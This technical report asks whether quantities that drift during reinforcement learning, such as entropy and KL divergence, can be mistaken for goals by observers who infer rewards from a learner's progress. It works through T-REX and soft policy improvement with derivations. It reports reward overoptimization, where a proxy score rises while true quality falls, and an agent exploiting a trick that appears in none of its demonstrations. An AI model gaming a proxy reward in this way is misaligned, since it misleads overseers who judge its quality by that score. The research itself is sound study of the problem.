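# Quantities other than entropy that drift during reinforcement learning, and whether they can be mistaken for goals

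## How an observer infers a reward from a learner's progress

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent or learner, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches how an agent behaves and tries to work out which reward it is optimising. Most inverse methods assume that the agent already behaves almost optimally. In a smaller family of methods without that assumption, the observer watches an agent that is still learning and treats the direction in which it changes as evidence about its reward.

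Reward is rarely the only quantity that changes steadily during training. The learner moves away from its starting behaviour, repeats itself more and visits fewer different states. Its network weights grow, the features inside the network lose variety, and its episodes or answers change in length. A drift statistic is any measurable quantity that moves steadily in one direction during training, whether or not the reward depends on it. An observer who assumes that whatever keeps rising must be the goal could mistake a drift statistic for the goal. Which statistics the observer makes this mistake with depends on how the observer infers the reward.

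### Policies, trajectories and entropy

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in one episode, and the sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return. (Many papers discount later rewards by a constant factor per step, but this doesn't affect anything below.) For a language model, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the trajectory is the finished answer. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the learner at one moment of training. An observer with checkpoints from throughout training can run the learner as it was early, midway and late.

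Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes better-than-expected actions more probable but clips the ratio of new to old action probabilities, which removes the incentive to change the policy much in one update. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which scores each answer against other answers to the same question instead of using the usual separate network to estimate how good a situation is. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as replacing human feedback with an automatic check. For example, a language model receives a reward when a program confirms its final answer to a mathematics problem.

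The best-known drifting quantity is policy entropy, a measure of how spread out the action probabilities are:

$$H(\pi(\cdot|s)) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s).$$

A policy that picks between two actions with equal probability has an entropy of about 0.69 (with natural logarithms). The entropy is about 0.50 if the policy picks one action 80% of the time, and zero if it always picks the same one. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy falls substantially during RLVR, to a very low level, and that it falls faster on prompts from the training domain than on others. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists this collapse among the recurring limitations of RLVR.

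Entropy therefore often falls as skill rises, but not always. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found that reasoning performance did not consistently rise or fall with overall entropy in a set of training runs with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model. The usual average also mixes successful answers with failed ones, and reasoning tokens with formatting. An observer who assumed that a more certain model was a better one would sometimes be right, but for reasons that have little to do with the reward. This report uses entropy as a familiar case for comparison with the less familiar quantities below.

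### T-REX: a reward from a ranking

Observers can infer a reward from several kinds of record. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) uses the learner's consecutive policies, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) uses the updates to the learner's parameters. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation, or T-REX, which needs the least information of the three. It requires only recordings of states and a ranking of those recordings from worst to best, without the learner's actions or parameters.

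Older inverse methods look for a reward under which the demonstrations appear close to optimal, so a program that copies a mediocre demonstrator ends up mediocre too. To avoid this, Brown and colleagues looked for a reward that gives higher-ranked demonstrations higher scores. This rules out some useless answers, such as a reward of zero everywhere, which makes any behaviour optimal but scores every demonstration the same.

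The method begins with trajectories $\tau_1, \ldots, \tau_m$, ranked from worst to best. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ takes in one state at a time and outputs a number $\hat r_\theta(s)$, the guessed reward for being in that state. Adding these numbers along trajectory $\tau_i$ gives its predicted return, $G_i$. Training then adjusts the network until better-ranked trajectories get higher predicted returns, by minimising

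$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{i<j} \log \frac{e^{G_j}}{e^{G_i} + e^{G_j}},$$

where the sum runs over pairs in which $\tau_j$ ranks above $\tau_i$. The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the ranking being the right way round. It depends only on the gap between the two predicted returns, and the loss for one pair comes to $-\log \sigma(\text{gap})$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. A gap of zero costs 0.69. If the better trajectory leads by 2 the cost drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the cost is 2.13. This is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, dating from 1952, and *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) notes how widely preference learning uses the same loss, often without naming the model.

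A handful of full trajectories gives few comparisons, so Brown and colleagues compared excerpts from them. For simulated robots, they drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step excerpts and gave each excerpt the rank of its trajectory. Some of these labels are wrong, since a poor run can contain a good moment. For most of their Atari games, they drew 6,000 pairs of excerpts, 50 to 100 observations long, and required the excerpt from the better trajectory to start at least as late in its episode as the excerpt from the worse one. They report that this worked better than random pairing, partly because it encourages rewards that increase as the game progresses. Such rewards are sensible in most games, but the requirement also means that the labels partly encode how much time has passed within the episode, whatever stage of training the trajectories came from.

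In the last step, a fresh PPO agent trains on $\hat r_\theta$ as though it were the real reward, without using the ranking. For the robots, the agent received the average output of five separately trained networks plus a standard penalty for large joint forces. The researchers checked that the penalty alone did not produce any forward movement. They hope the network has learned a pattern in the ranked trajectories that continues to hold for behavior better than the best of them. Relying on an inferred reward for such behavior is called reward extrapolation.

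With 12 demonstrations per Atari game, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and more than doubled its score in four. In Breakout the best demonstration scored 32, and the agent trained on the learned reward averaged 221. The agent scored nothing in Hero, and in Pong the learned reward favoured long games without a decisive result. In Q\*bert the best demonstration scored 800 and the agent averaged 32,346, yet the learned reward predicted real scores poorly. The agent had found a repeatable trick, luring an enemy off the edge of the board, that appears in none of the demonstrations. A high score is therefore rather weak evidence that the observer has identified the reward correctly.

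### Ranking by time alone

The experiments above ranked trajectories by their true returns, which an observer in the field would not have. Brown and colleagues therefore tried ranking trajectories by the order in which the learner produced them, treating later ones as better. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) lists watching a learner improve as one automatic source of preferences. Another is adding noise to demonstrations, which is the basis of a related method called D-REX.

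The test used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, whose task is to move forward as fast as possible without falling. The researchers trained a PPO agent on the true reward for 500 updates, saved a checkpoint every five updates, and recorded one 1,000-step trajectory from each checkpoint. They built "stages" of increasing quality from the worst trajectories: the worst 9, 12 and 24 for HalfCheetah, the worst 9, 12 and 18 for Hopper, and the worst 12 and 40 for Ant. For each stage they ran T-REX once with the true ranking and once with the trajectories sorted by time. The figures below are distances travelled, averaged over 25 trials except for the demonstrations.

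| Robot and stage | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, time ranking | PPO on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah 3 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 199.1 |
| Hopper 1 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 2 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 15.9 |
| Hopper 3 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 15.9 |
| Ant 1 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 182.2 |
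| Ant 2 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 182.2 |

Time labels did about as well as true ones, scoring higher in four rows and lower in four. They beat the best demonstration everywhere except in the second Ant stage, where the true ranking also failed. Results sometimes varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of 57 for the third HalfCheetah stage with time labels. Brown and colleagues write that the time-ranked policies outperformed two other imitation methods on every stage except the second for Ant. In their appendix, however, one of those methods, generative adversarial imitation learning (which also received the demonstrator's actions), has a slightly higher average on the third Hopper stage, 12.6 against 11.2.

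T-REX still works when some labels are wrong. In a separate Hopper test, the researchers scrambled a correct ranking by swapping adjacent items, and performance held up until about 15% of pairs were in the wrong order. They also asked paid workers to compare pairs of Atari videos. The workers' majority choices matched the true ranking for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

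The time-ranking test shows that an observer can get useful behaviour from the order of events alone, but it cannot show whether the observer has recovered the goal. The learner trained on the true reward, and reward rose with time over those 500 updates, as did everything else that training moves. A network that tracked some by-product of training would therefore have fitted the same labels. Sorting the demonstrations into stages by true return also added a little information that a real observer would lack.

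The test does rule out by-products with no connection to movement, because a new agent trained on the learned reward travelled a long way, usually further than any demonstration. It does not rule out quantities that rise during training and also happen to produce forward motion when an agent increases them, which might include how upright the body is or how long the stride is. The HalfCheetah pictures fit this reading as well as the charitable one. In the earliest demonstrations the robot mostly crawls, and the T-REX policy trained on them crawls in much the same way, only faster.

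To distinguish the goal from a by-product, an experimenter would have to let time pass while reward stayed constant, or make the reward independent of behaviour. Brown and colleagues ran no such control, but they did not need one to test whether the method worked without explicit rankings.

### What the time labels contain

From the loss used by Brown and colleagues, we derive the most that T-REX can extract from time labels in the simplest case, with two checkpoints. Brown and colleagues do not state this result themselves.

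Let $p_E(\tau)$ be the probability that the early policy produces trajectory $\tau$, and $p_L(\tau)$ the probability that the late policy does. Draw one trajectory from each, shuffle them, and call them $a$ and $b$. Either $a$ is the late one, which has probability proportional to $p_L(a)\,p_E(b)$, or $b$ is, with probability proportional to $p_L(b)\,p_E(a)$. Hence

$$P(a \text{ is late}) = \frac{p_L(a)\,p_E(b)}{p_L(a)\,p_E(b) + p_L(b)\,p_E(a)} = \sigma\big(\ell(a) - \ell(b)\big), \qquad \ell(\tau) = \log\frac{p_L(\tau)}{p_E(\tau)}.$$

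T-REX models the same probability as $\sigma$ of a difference between two predicted returns. On average, a logarithmic loss is lowest when the modelled probability equals the true one. So the best possible score for a trajectory is $\ell(\tau)$, up to a constant that cancels in every comparison. This is the late-to-early log ratio: the logarithm of how much likelier the trajectory is under the later policy than under the earlier one. (If one checkpoint can produce trajectories that the other never does, the ratio is infinite or zero for those, and the scores simply run to extremes.)

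The ratio also splits neatly into steps. The probability of a trajectory is a product of the probability of the starting state, the probabilities of the actions, and the probabilities of the environment's responses. Only the actions depend on the policy, so the rest cancels:

$$\ell(\tau) = \sum_t \log \frac{\pi_L(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t|s_t)}.$$

A reward function that takes actions as input represents this exactly, with one term per step. The T-REX network takes only states as input, so in general it can only approximate it. For excerpts one state long, the same argument gives the log of the ratio of the late policy's visit frequency for that state to the early policy's.

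No reward appears in these formulas. Take a learner with one state and two actions, left and right. Early on it chooses each half the time, and later it goes right 80% of the time. Its late-to-early log ratio is $\log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ for each step right and $\log(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ for each step left, so the observer will conclude that the reward for going right is about 1.4 higher than for going left. The environment may have rewarded going right, or both actions may have earned the same reward and the policy drifted right through noise in its updates, with nothing to correct it. The observer gets the same trajectories and labels in both cases, so it infers the same reward. An agent trained on that reward will then go right every time, more often than the learner ever did.

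An observer who infers a reward from a change in probabilities has to assume something about why the probabilities changed. Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner is improving and that it shifts probability towards higher-valued actions in a specific, known way. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) make the dependence on such assumptions explicit by comparing two models of a learner. One is Boltzmann-rational, meaning that it chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their estimated reward. Its estimates converge on the true rewards, so the observer can recover rewards from action frequencies by taking logarithms. The average error shrinks as observations accumulate, provided the learner learns fast enough and no action's frequency falls towards zero.

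The other learner is "no-regret", meaning only that its average shortfall against the best fixed choice goes to zero. Here an observer can learn which action the learner prefers in each state, but in general nothing more about its preferences. The proof uses a learner that plays the same action forever, which is optimal both if that action gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, and if every action gives the same reward. Any guess the observer makes is badly wrong for at least one of these rewards, and the total error grows in proportion to the length of observation. Because all actions are equally good under the second reward, the proof is a simple example of the problem with drift statistics, that a fixed habit can look just like a preference.

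With more than two checkpoints, there may be no single score that matches every pair of checkpoints exactly. But suppose training keeps moving the policy in one direction, so that the log ratios between successive checkpoints are all positive multiples of the same function of the trajectory, up to additive constants. Then, given two trajectories from different checkpoints, the one with the higher value of that function is more likely to come from the later checkpoint, regardless of what caused the policy to change.

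An even simpler argument applies directly to drift statistics. It also follows from the loss, though the loss's inventors do not spell it out. Suppose a quantity $Q$ is a sum of per-step terms, $Q(\tau) = \sum_t g(s_t)$, and is higher in every later trajectory than in every earlier one. With $g$ as the reward, the predicted returns rank every pair correctly. If $g$ is multiplied by a large constant $c$, the loss on each pair, $\log(1 + e^{-c \cdot \text{gap}})$, shrinks towards zero, its lower bound. The true reward cannot improve on that, even if true returns rose just as consistently. If several quantities meet this condition, the labels do not distinguish between them, and the outcome depends on which one the network fits most easily.

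The condition is harder to meet because T-REX mostly compares excerpts of equal length, so $Q$ has to be higher within a typical window of about 50 steps, not just over a whole episode. It is easier to meet because $Q$ does not have to rise in every trajectory, which no real statistic does. It only matters how well $Q$ fits the time order compared with the true return. Ramponi and colleagues point out that many reinforcement learning algorithms, like human learners, do not improve at every step, so returns can be jagged. A by-product that rises smoothly while the return fluctuates would fit the time labels better than the true return does, and minimising the loss would favour it.

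### Five questions for a drift statistic

The argument so far gives a way of judging any particular statistic. Entropy illustrates most of the answers.

1. Can the observer see it? T-REX works from states alone, and on Atari the researchers even masked the score and the number of lives, so that the network could not simply read off progress. A quantity that exists only in the learner's weights is out of reach unless it leaves a trace in behaviour. It matters far more to observers who use parameters, whether they have them directly or reconstruct them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), for example, uses only states and actions but assumes a known learning rate and a known update rule. Entropy sits in between. One trajectory does not reveal the probabilities behind it, though many visits to the same states do.

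2. Can it be written as a sum of per-step rewards? The distance a robot covers can, since each step adds its own part. The greatest height reached in an episode cannot in general, unless the state keeps a record of it. Entropy raises a subtler problem, because a reward has to be one fixed function while entropy depends on whichever policy is current. The nearest fixed substitute is $\log \pi_L(a|s)$, the log-probability of an action under the last checkpoint, which tends to be higher in trajectories from later in training.

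3. Does it move steadily, and in the same direction across runs? A quantity that rises in one run and falls in the next could mislead someone who watches a single learner, but not someone who watches twenty. The downward course of entropy in RLVR is common without being fixed. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* identifies three factors that alter it: the clipping threshold, the number of updates made on stale data, and the diversity of the training set.

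4. Would a policy trained to increase it behave as the learner later does? This corresponds to the second half of T-REX, where a new agent optimises the inferred reward. Many statistics that sort trajectories well would fail here. An agent rewarded purely for being certain could settle on any habit at all, including useless ones, and an observer who compared it with the real learner would notice. An agent rewarded with $\log \pi_L(a|s)$ would stick closely to what the late learner most often does, and the mistake would be much harder to spot.

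5. Does it move when the reward carries no information? A random-reward run is a training run in which the reward is independent of what the learner does. If a statistic climbs there as fast as it does in ordinary training, its climb in ordinary training tells an observer nothing about the goal. If it stays flat, the reward probably has something to do with its movement elsewhere, though the statistic may still be a side effect of success. No amount of watching a learner with a meaningful reward can answer this question, because time and reward rise together there.

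## KL divergence from the initial policy

A learner that improves has to behave differently from the way it behaved at the start. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different. For a starting policy $\pi_0$, a current policy $\pi$, a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, it is

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right],$$

where the average runs over answers from the current policy. The divergence is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The learner from the previous section, which went from choosing left and right equally often to going right 80% of the time, has moved $0.8 \times 0.47 + 0.2 \times (-0.92) = 0.19$ nats.

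Many training recipes for language models subtract a multiple $\beta$ of this divergence from the reward to keep the model close to a fixed reference model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference is most often the instruction-tuned model, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Training logs therefore routinely include the KL curve, and engineers partly control its shape through the penalty.

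### Estimating it from samples

Summing over every possible answer is infeasible, so practitioners sample answers from the current model $\pi$ and compare their log-probabilities under $\pi$ and the initial model $\pi_0$. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies the two most common formulas. The first, K1, averages the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the sampled answers. The second, K3, uses the inverse ratio $r = \pi_0/\pi$ for each token and averages $r - 1 - \log r$. Both give the correct divergence on average, because the mean of $r$ under the current policy is 1, so K3's extra term, $r - 1$, averages to zero.

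K3 usually varies less than K1. In the left–right example, K1 gives 0.47 for a step right and −0.92 for a step left, while K3 gives 0.10 and 0.58. Both average 0.19, but the standard deviation per sample is 0.55 for K1 and 0.20 for K3. The average of a short log of K1 values can be negative, although the true divergence never is.

The log ratio of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log ratios, so the KL divergence over whole answers equals the expected sum of the per-token divergences. A model that diverges from the initial policy by 0.01 nats per token diverges by 10 nats over answers of 1,000 tokens. If answers grow longer during training, the total can rise while the per-token figure stays constant.

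Even when a paper reports using a KL penalty, the penalty may not pull the policy towards the reference as its formula suggests. Shah and colleagues show that if K1 goes directly into the loss, its gradient averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems this way, training became unstable at three of the four penalty strengths they tried. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, the usual choice with GRPO, but its gradient is that of the KL divergence with the two policies swapped. Of the four arrangements (K1 or K3, in the reward or the loss), only subtracting K1 from the reward gave the correct gradient on average, and it also produced better models in their comparisons.

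### What it adds to entropy

Suppose that the starting policy picks uniformly among $|A|$ actions. Then $\log \pi_0(a|s) = -\log|A|$ for every action, and in each state

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log \pi(a|s) + \log|A| = \log|A| - H(\pi(\cdot|s)).$$

The divergence is then a constant minus the entropy. In the example, it is $0.69 - 0.50 = 0.19$. If a small robot or game agent started out acting at random, an observer who already knows its entropy learns nothing more from its KL divergence in the same states.

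A pretrained language model starts far from uniform, so its entropy can change without a matching change in its KL divergence from the initial policy, and vice versa. Suppose a policy begins at (0.9, 0.1) and ends at (0.1, 0.9). Its entropy is 0.33 nats at both ends, but its KL divergence from the initial policy is 1.76 nats. If it ends at (0.5, 0.5), entropy rises to 0.69 and KL divergence rises to 0.51. KL divergence goes up whichever way the policy leaves its starting point, so it is a more dependable indicator than entropy of how far training has gone.

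### Steady movement and random movement

Let $\theta_0$ be the initial parameters and $\Delta$ the total change in them so far. The divergence is zero at $\Delta = 0$ and can't go below zero, so its expansion has no linear term. For small changes,

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^{\top} F \Delta,$$

where the matrix $F$, the Fisher information, records how strongly each parameter direction affects the action probabilities. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, use the same expansion to bound how far the weights can move in one update of RLVR.

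How the divergence grows over time depends on how successive updates fit together. If every update adds the same vector $m$, then after $t$ updates $\Delta = tm$ and

$$\text{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,t^2\, m^{\top} F m.$$

If the updates are independent random steps with mean zero and covariance $C$, the cross terms average out, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{KL}] \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,t\, \text{tr}(FC),$$

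where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. Twice as much training quadruples the divergence in the first case and doubles it in the second.

For a two-action policy, the natural parameter is the log-odds of going right, and $F$ is 0.25 at equal odds. One step of 0.1 produces a divergence of 0.00125. Ten steps in the same direction produce about 0.125 by the formula and 0.111 exactly. Ten steps with random signs produce about 0.0125 on average. The divergence still rises, as it will in any policy that takes random steps, because almost every direction leads away from the starting point.

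Real updates contain both a steady part and noise, and their contributions to the KL divergence add up to $\tfrac{1}{2}(t^2\, m^{\top}Fm + t\,\text{tr}(FC))$. If the noise in a typical update is ten times as long as the steady part, measured with $F$, the two contributions are equal after 100 updates. The KL curve looks nearly straight before that and bends upwards afterwards. Plotting it on logarithmic axes could therefore show which part dominates, since the slope is about 1 for noise and 2 for the steady part.

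A slope of 2 would show that updates kept pointing the same way, which is some evidence of a cause beyond noise. That cause need not be the reward, since an entropy bonus or any systematic bias in the update rule also pushes in a consistent direction. The slope is also hard to interpret in practice, because a changing learning rate bends the curve, momentum makes neighbouring updates resemble each other, and the expansion fails once the policy has moved far. In a single state, the divergence can't exceed $-\log$ of the smallest starting probability, so it must eventually level off.

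### Reward against distance

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this growth in an older kind of training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward comes from a network trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. To avoid the cost of human judgements, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller proxy reward models on at most 90% of these labels, then used PPO to train language models from the GPT-3 family, with the proxies supplying the reward.

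Without a KL penalty, the divergence rose approximately monotonically, roughly as the square of the number of steps. Gao and colleagues attribute the growth to each step changing the policy left by the previous one. Random steps would do this too but give only linear growth, so quadratic growth also requires successive changes to point in similar directions. With stronger penalties, the curve levelled off.

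The proxy score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, as earlier work had also found, although Gao and colleagues could not fit it satisfactorily. The expansion above suggests a reason for the square-root relationship. A policy not yet optimised for the reward is unlikely to be at a peak of it, so for small changes the reward should vary linearly with $\Delta$, while the divergence varies with the square of $\Delta$. Along a fixed direction, reward is then proportional to $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$. If KL also grows as the square of time, both the proxy reward and $\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ grow in proportion to time. An observer with only time-ranked checkpoints from such a run could not tell the two apart by their trend.

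The gold score followed a different course. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, Gao and colleagues fitted it by

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight). Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Beyond it, the answers get worse by the gold standard while the divergence and the proxy score keep rising. Someone who took distance from the start as a sign of answer quality would have been right early in the run and wrong later.

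The KL divergence from the initial policy limits how much reward a learner can have gained, but it does not guarantee any gain. For small changes, the largest gain at a given divergence comes from raising the probability of each action in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. This gain is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward under the initial policy. With two equally likely actions that give rewards of 1 and 0, a divergence of 0.02 allows a gain of at most about 0.10. Moving equally far towards the worse action loses about 0.10, and if both actions give the same reward, the move gains nothing.

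Gao and colleagues give the same warning more generally: some changes to a policy are orthogonal to the reward and raise KL without raising either score, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and barely raise KL. Different optimisation methods also use very different amounts of KL. One alternative to reinforcement learning is to draw $n$ answers from the unchanged model and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is only about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 for $n = 60{,}000$. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Model size matters too. After the same number of steps, a policy with 6 billion parameters had a lower KL than one with 1.2 billion.

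### Runs with and without a penalty

Recipes for reasoning models have since split over whether to restrain the drift. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely copied recipe, drops the KL penalty on the grounds that it is unnecessary, since a model learning long chains of reasoning can diverge significantly from its initial policy. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replication attempts, lists Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the other projects that left the penalty out and still got strong results. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept it and also reported substantial gains.

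The survey also describes an ablation by the Skywork-OR1 team on a distilled 7-billion-parameter model. With the penalty on, the divergence fell quickly towards zero and accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, levelled off. The team therefore left out the penalty, which the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) says held back performance, especially late in training.

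*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the KL penalty for stability in long runs, but finds that the KL term may increasingly dominate the loss and shrink the updates. To counter this, it periodically replaces the reference model with a recent snapshot of the learner. Each reset returns the measured divergence to zero, although the model is no closer to its initial policy. The KL curve from such a run therefore has a sawtooth shape that reflects the reset schedule more than the learner's behavior. To measure the total drift, an observer would have to recompute the distance from the original checkpoint.

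Zhu and colleagues show that even without the KL penalty, clipping the probability ratio bounds the divergence between successive policies when steps are small, and they observed a bounded change in KL during a run with the DAPO recipe. But a bound on each update only weakly limits the total divergence. If no update may exceed $K$ nats and $F$ stays roughly constant, $T$ updates in the same direction can reach $T^2K$, while updates in random directions reach only about $TK$. With $K$ at one millionth of a nat, 1,000 updates could produce a full nat of divergence in the first case and about a thousandth of a nat in the second.

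In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used KL drift as a sign of progress. They froze some of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's weights and trained the rest, assuming that divergence from the base model would grow more slowly if the freezing impeded learning. It grew slowest when they trained only the "principal" weights, those with the largest magnitudes in a simplified, low-rank version of each weight matrix. When they instead trained the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, divergence grew much as it did in ordinary training. In this case the accuracy results fit the same pattern, with the first model doing worst and the second reaching a score comparable to full training. The experimenters knew the reward and could check their inference against it, which an outside observer cannot do.

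### A reward from two consecutive policies

KL divergence enters reward inference directly in *Learning from a Learner*. Jacq and colleagues model each change in the learner as a soft policy improvement. The learner works out the soft value $Q(s,a)$ of each action under its current policy $\pi_1$, meaning the expected future reward plus a bonus of $\alpha$ times the entropy of its later choices. It then switches to

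$$\pi_2(a|s) \propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}.$$

Under this assumption, two consecutive policies are enough to recover a reward. Their theorem gives it as

$$\bar r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi_2(a|s) + \alpha\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_1(\cdot|s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot|s')\big)\big],$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state.

The proof takes two steps. Taking logarithms of the improvement rule gives $\alpha \log \pi_2(a|s) = Q(s,a) - \alpha \log Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. So $\alpha \log \pi_2$ equals the soft value apart from a term that depends only on the state. Jacq and colleagues show that a shift of this kind in the values corresponds to reward shaping, which adds $f(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')]$ to the reward for some function $f$ and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The second step uses the fact that a soft value equals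 the immediate reward plus the discounted soft value of what follows. Putting $\alpha \log \pi_2$ in place of $Q$ gives

$$\alpha\log\pi_2(a|s) = \bar r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha \log \pi_2(a'|s') - \alpha \log \pi_1(a'|s')\big],$$

with the next action $a'$ drawn from $\pi_1$. The last bracket averages to $-\alpha$ times the divergence from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

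The recovered reward therefore has two parts, the log-probability of the action under the later policy and a term that rewards the agent for reaching states where the learner's behaviour changed most. The inferred reward thus includes a drift statistic. If the learner makes soft improvements, this term belongs in the reward, and the inferred reward gives the correct optimal policy.

Jacq and colleagues checked this in a small grid world with deterministic moves, $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\alpha = 0.3$. The first policy chose actions uniformly and scored −19.7. The second, one soft improvement later, scored 0.72, still far below the highest possible score of 5.68. An observer with exact knowledge of both policies recovered a reward whose optimal policy achieved that highest score.

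A harder version gave the observer only 1,000 state–action pairs per update, from which it had to estimate the policies. It also assumed the wrong entropy weight, 0.7, and watched learners that used other algorithms. These are the results, averaged over ten runs:

| Learner's method | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy iteration | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
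| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| "Random improvements" | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases and slightly worse with Q-learning, where the spread between runs exceeds the difference. Jacq and colleagues made the policies in the last row by interpolating at random points between the uniform policy and the optimal one. Every policy in that series therefore leaned towards the true goal, so the row is not a test with noise.

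They also tested the observer on PPO learners controlling simulated robots. On a scale where the first observed policy scores 0 and the last scores 1, the observer scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper. They suspect that Hopper's frequent early falls made the fallen state look rewarding, but they did not test this. The observer had two advantages in these tests. Its policy started as a copy of the learner's last observed behaviour, and its reward estimate started as the log-probability of actions under an imitation of that behaviour, which is the fixed substitute for entropy described in the previous section.

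### The same calculation when the change is noise

One state and two actions are enough to see how the theorem treats an accidental change. Let the policy go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3), with $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. The divergence from the first policy to the second is

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.7} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.3} = 0.087,$$

and the discount reduces it to 0.078. The recovered rewards are

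$$\log 0.7 + 0.078 = -0.28 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \log 0.3 + 0.078 = -1.13.$$

The KL term is the same for both actions here, so only the gap between them matters. The observer concludes that the reward for the first action is 0.85 higher than for the second.

The observer's answer of 0.85 is correct if the learner made a soft improvement. The observer would also get 0.85 if both actions had the same reward and the shift came from noise in the update. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a random shift violates its assumption, but the observer can't detect that violation from the two policies alone.

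An observer who sees more policies can partly check whether the learner is a soft improver. In this one-state problem, a soft improver finishes in one update because the current choice has no effect on future values. If the policy then moves to (0.8, 0.2), the second pair of policies implies a gap of 1.39, which contradicts the gap implied by the first pair. Jacq and colleagues' algorithm fits one reward to all the updates, so it would produce a compromise, and an observer could measure how badly that compromise fits. A poor fit would rule out soft improvement, but it would not show that the changes were noise, because an ordinary learner with a real reward and a small learning rate also approaches its goal gradually and produces the same kind of contradiction.

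Suppose instead that the policy in the example was (0.7, 0.3) both before and after the update. The KL term vanishes, but the recovered rewards are −0.36 and −1.20, again 0.85 apart. The inferred reward depends mostly on the later policy and little on how the update changed it. Soft improvement assumes that a learner without rewards would act uniformly, so any departure from uniform counts as preference. For a pretrained language model, this would make every habit of grammar and style part of the goal. The log ratio avoids this because it starts from the initial policy.

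### The average log ratio is a divergence

The previous section showed that the best T-REX score for telling late trajectories from early ones is the late-to-early log ratio, $\ell = \log(p_L/p_E)$. Its average over trajectories from the late policy is, by definition,

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_L}[\ell] = \text{KL}(p_L \,\|\, p_E).$$

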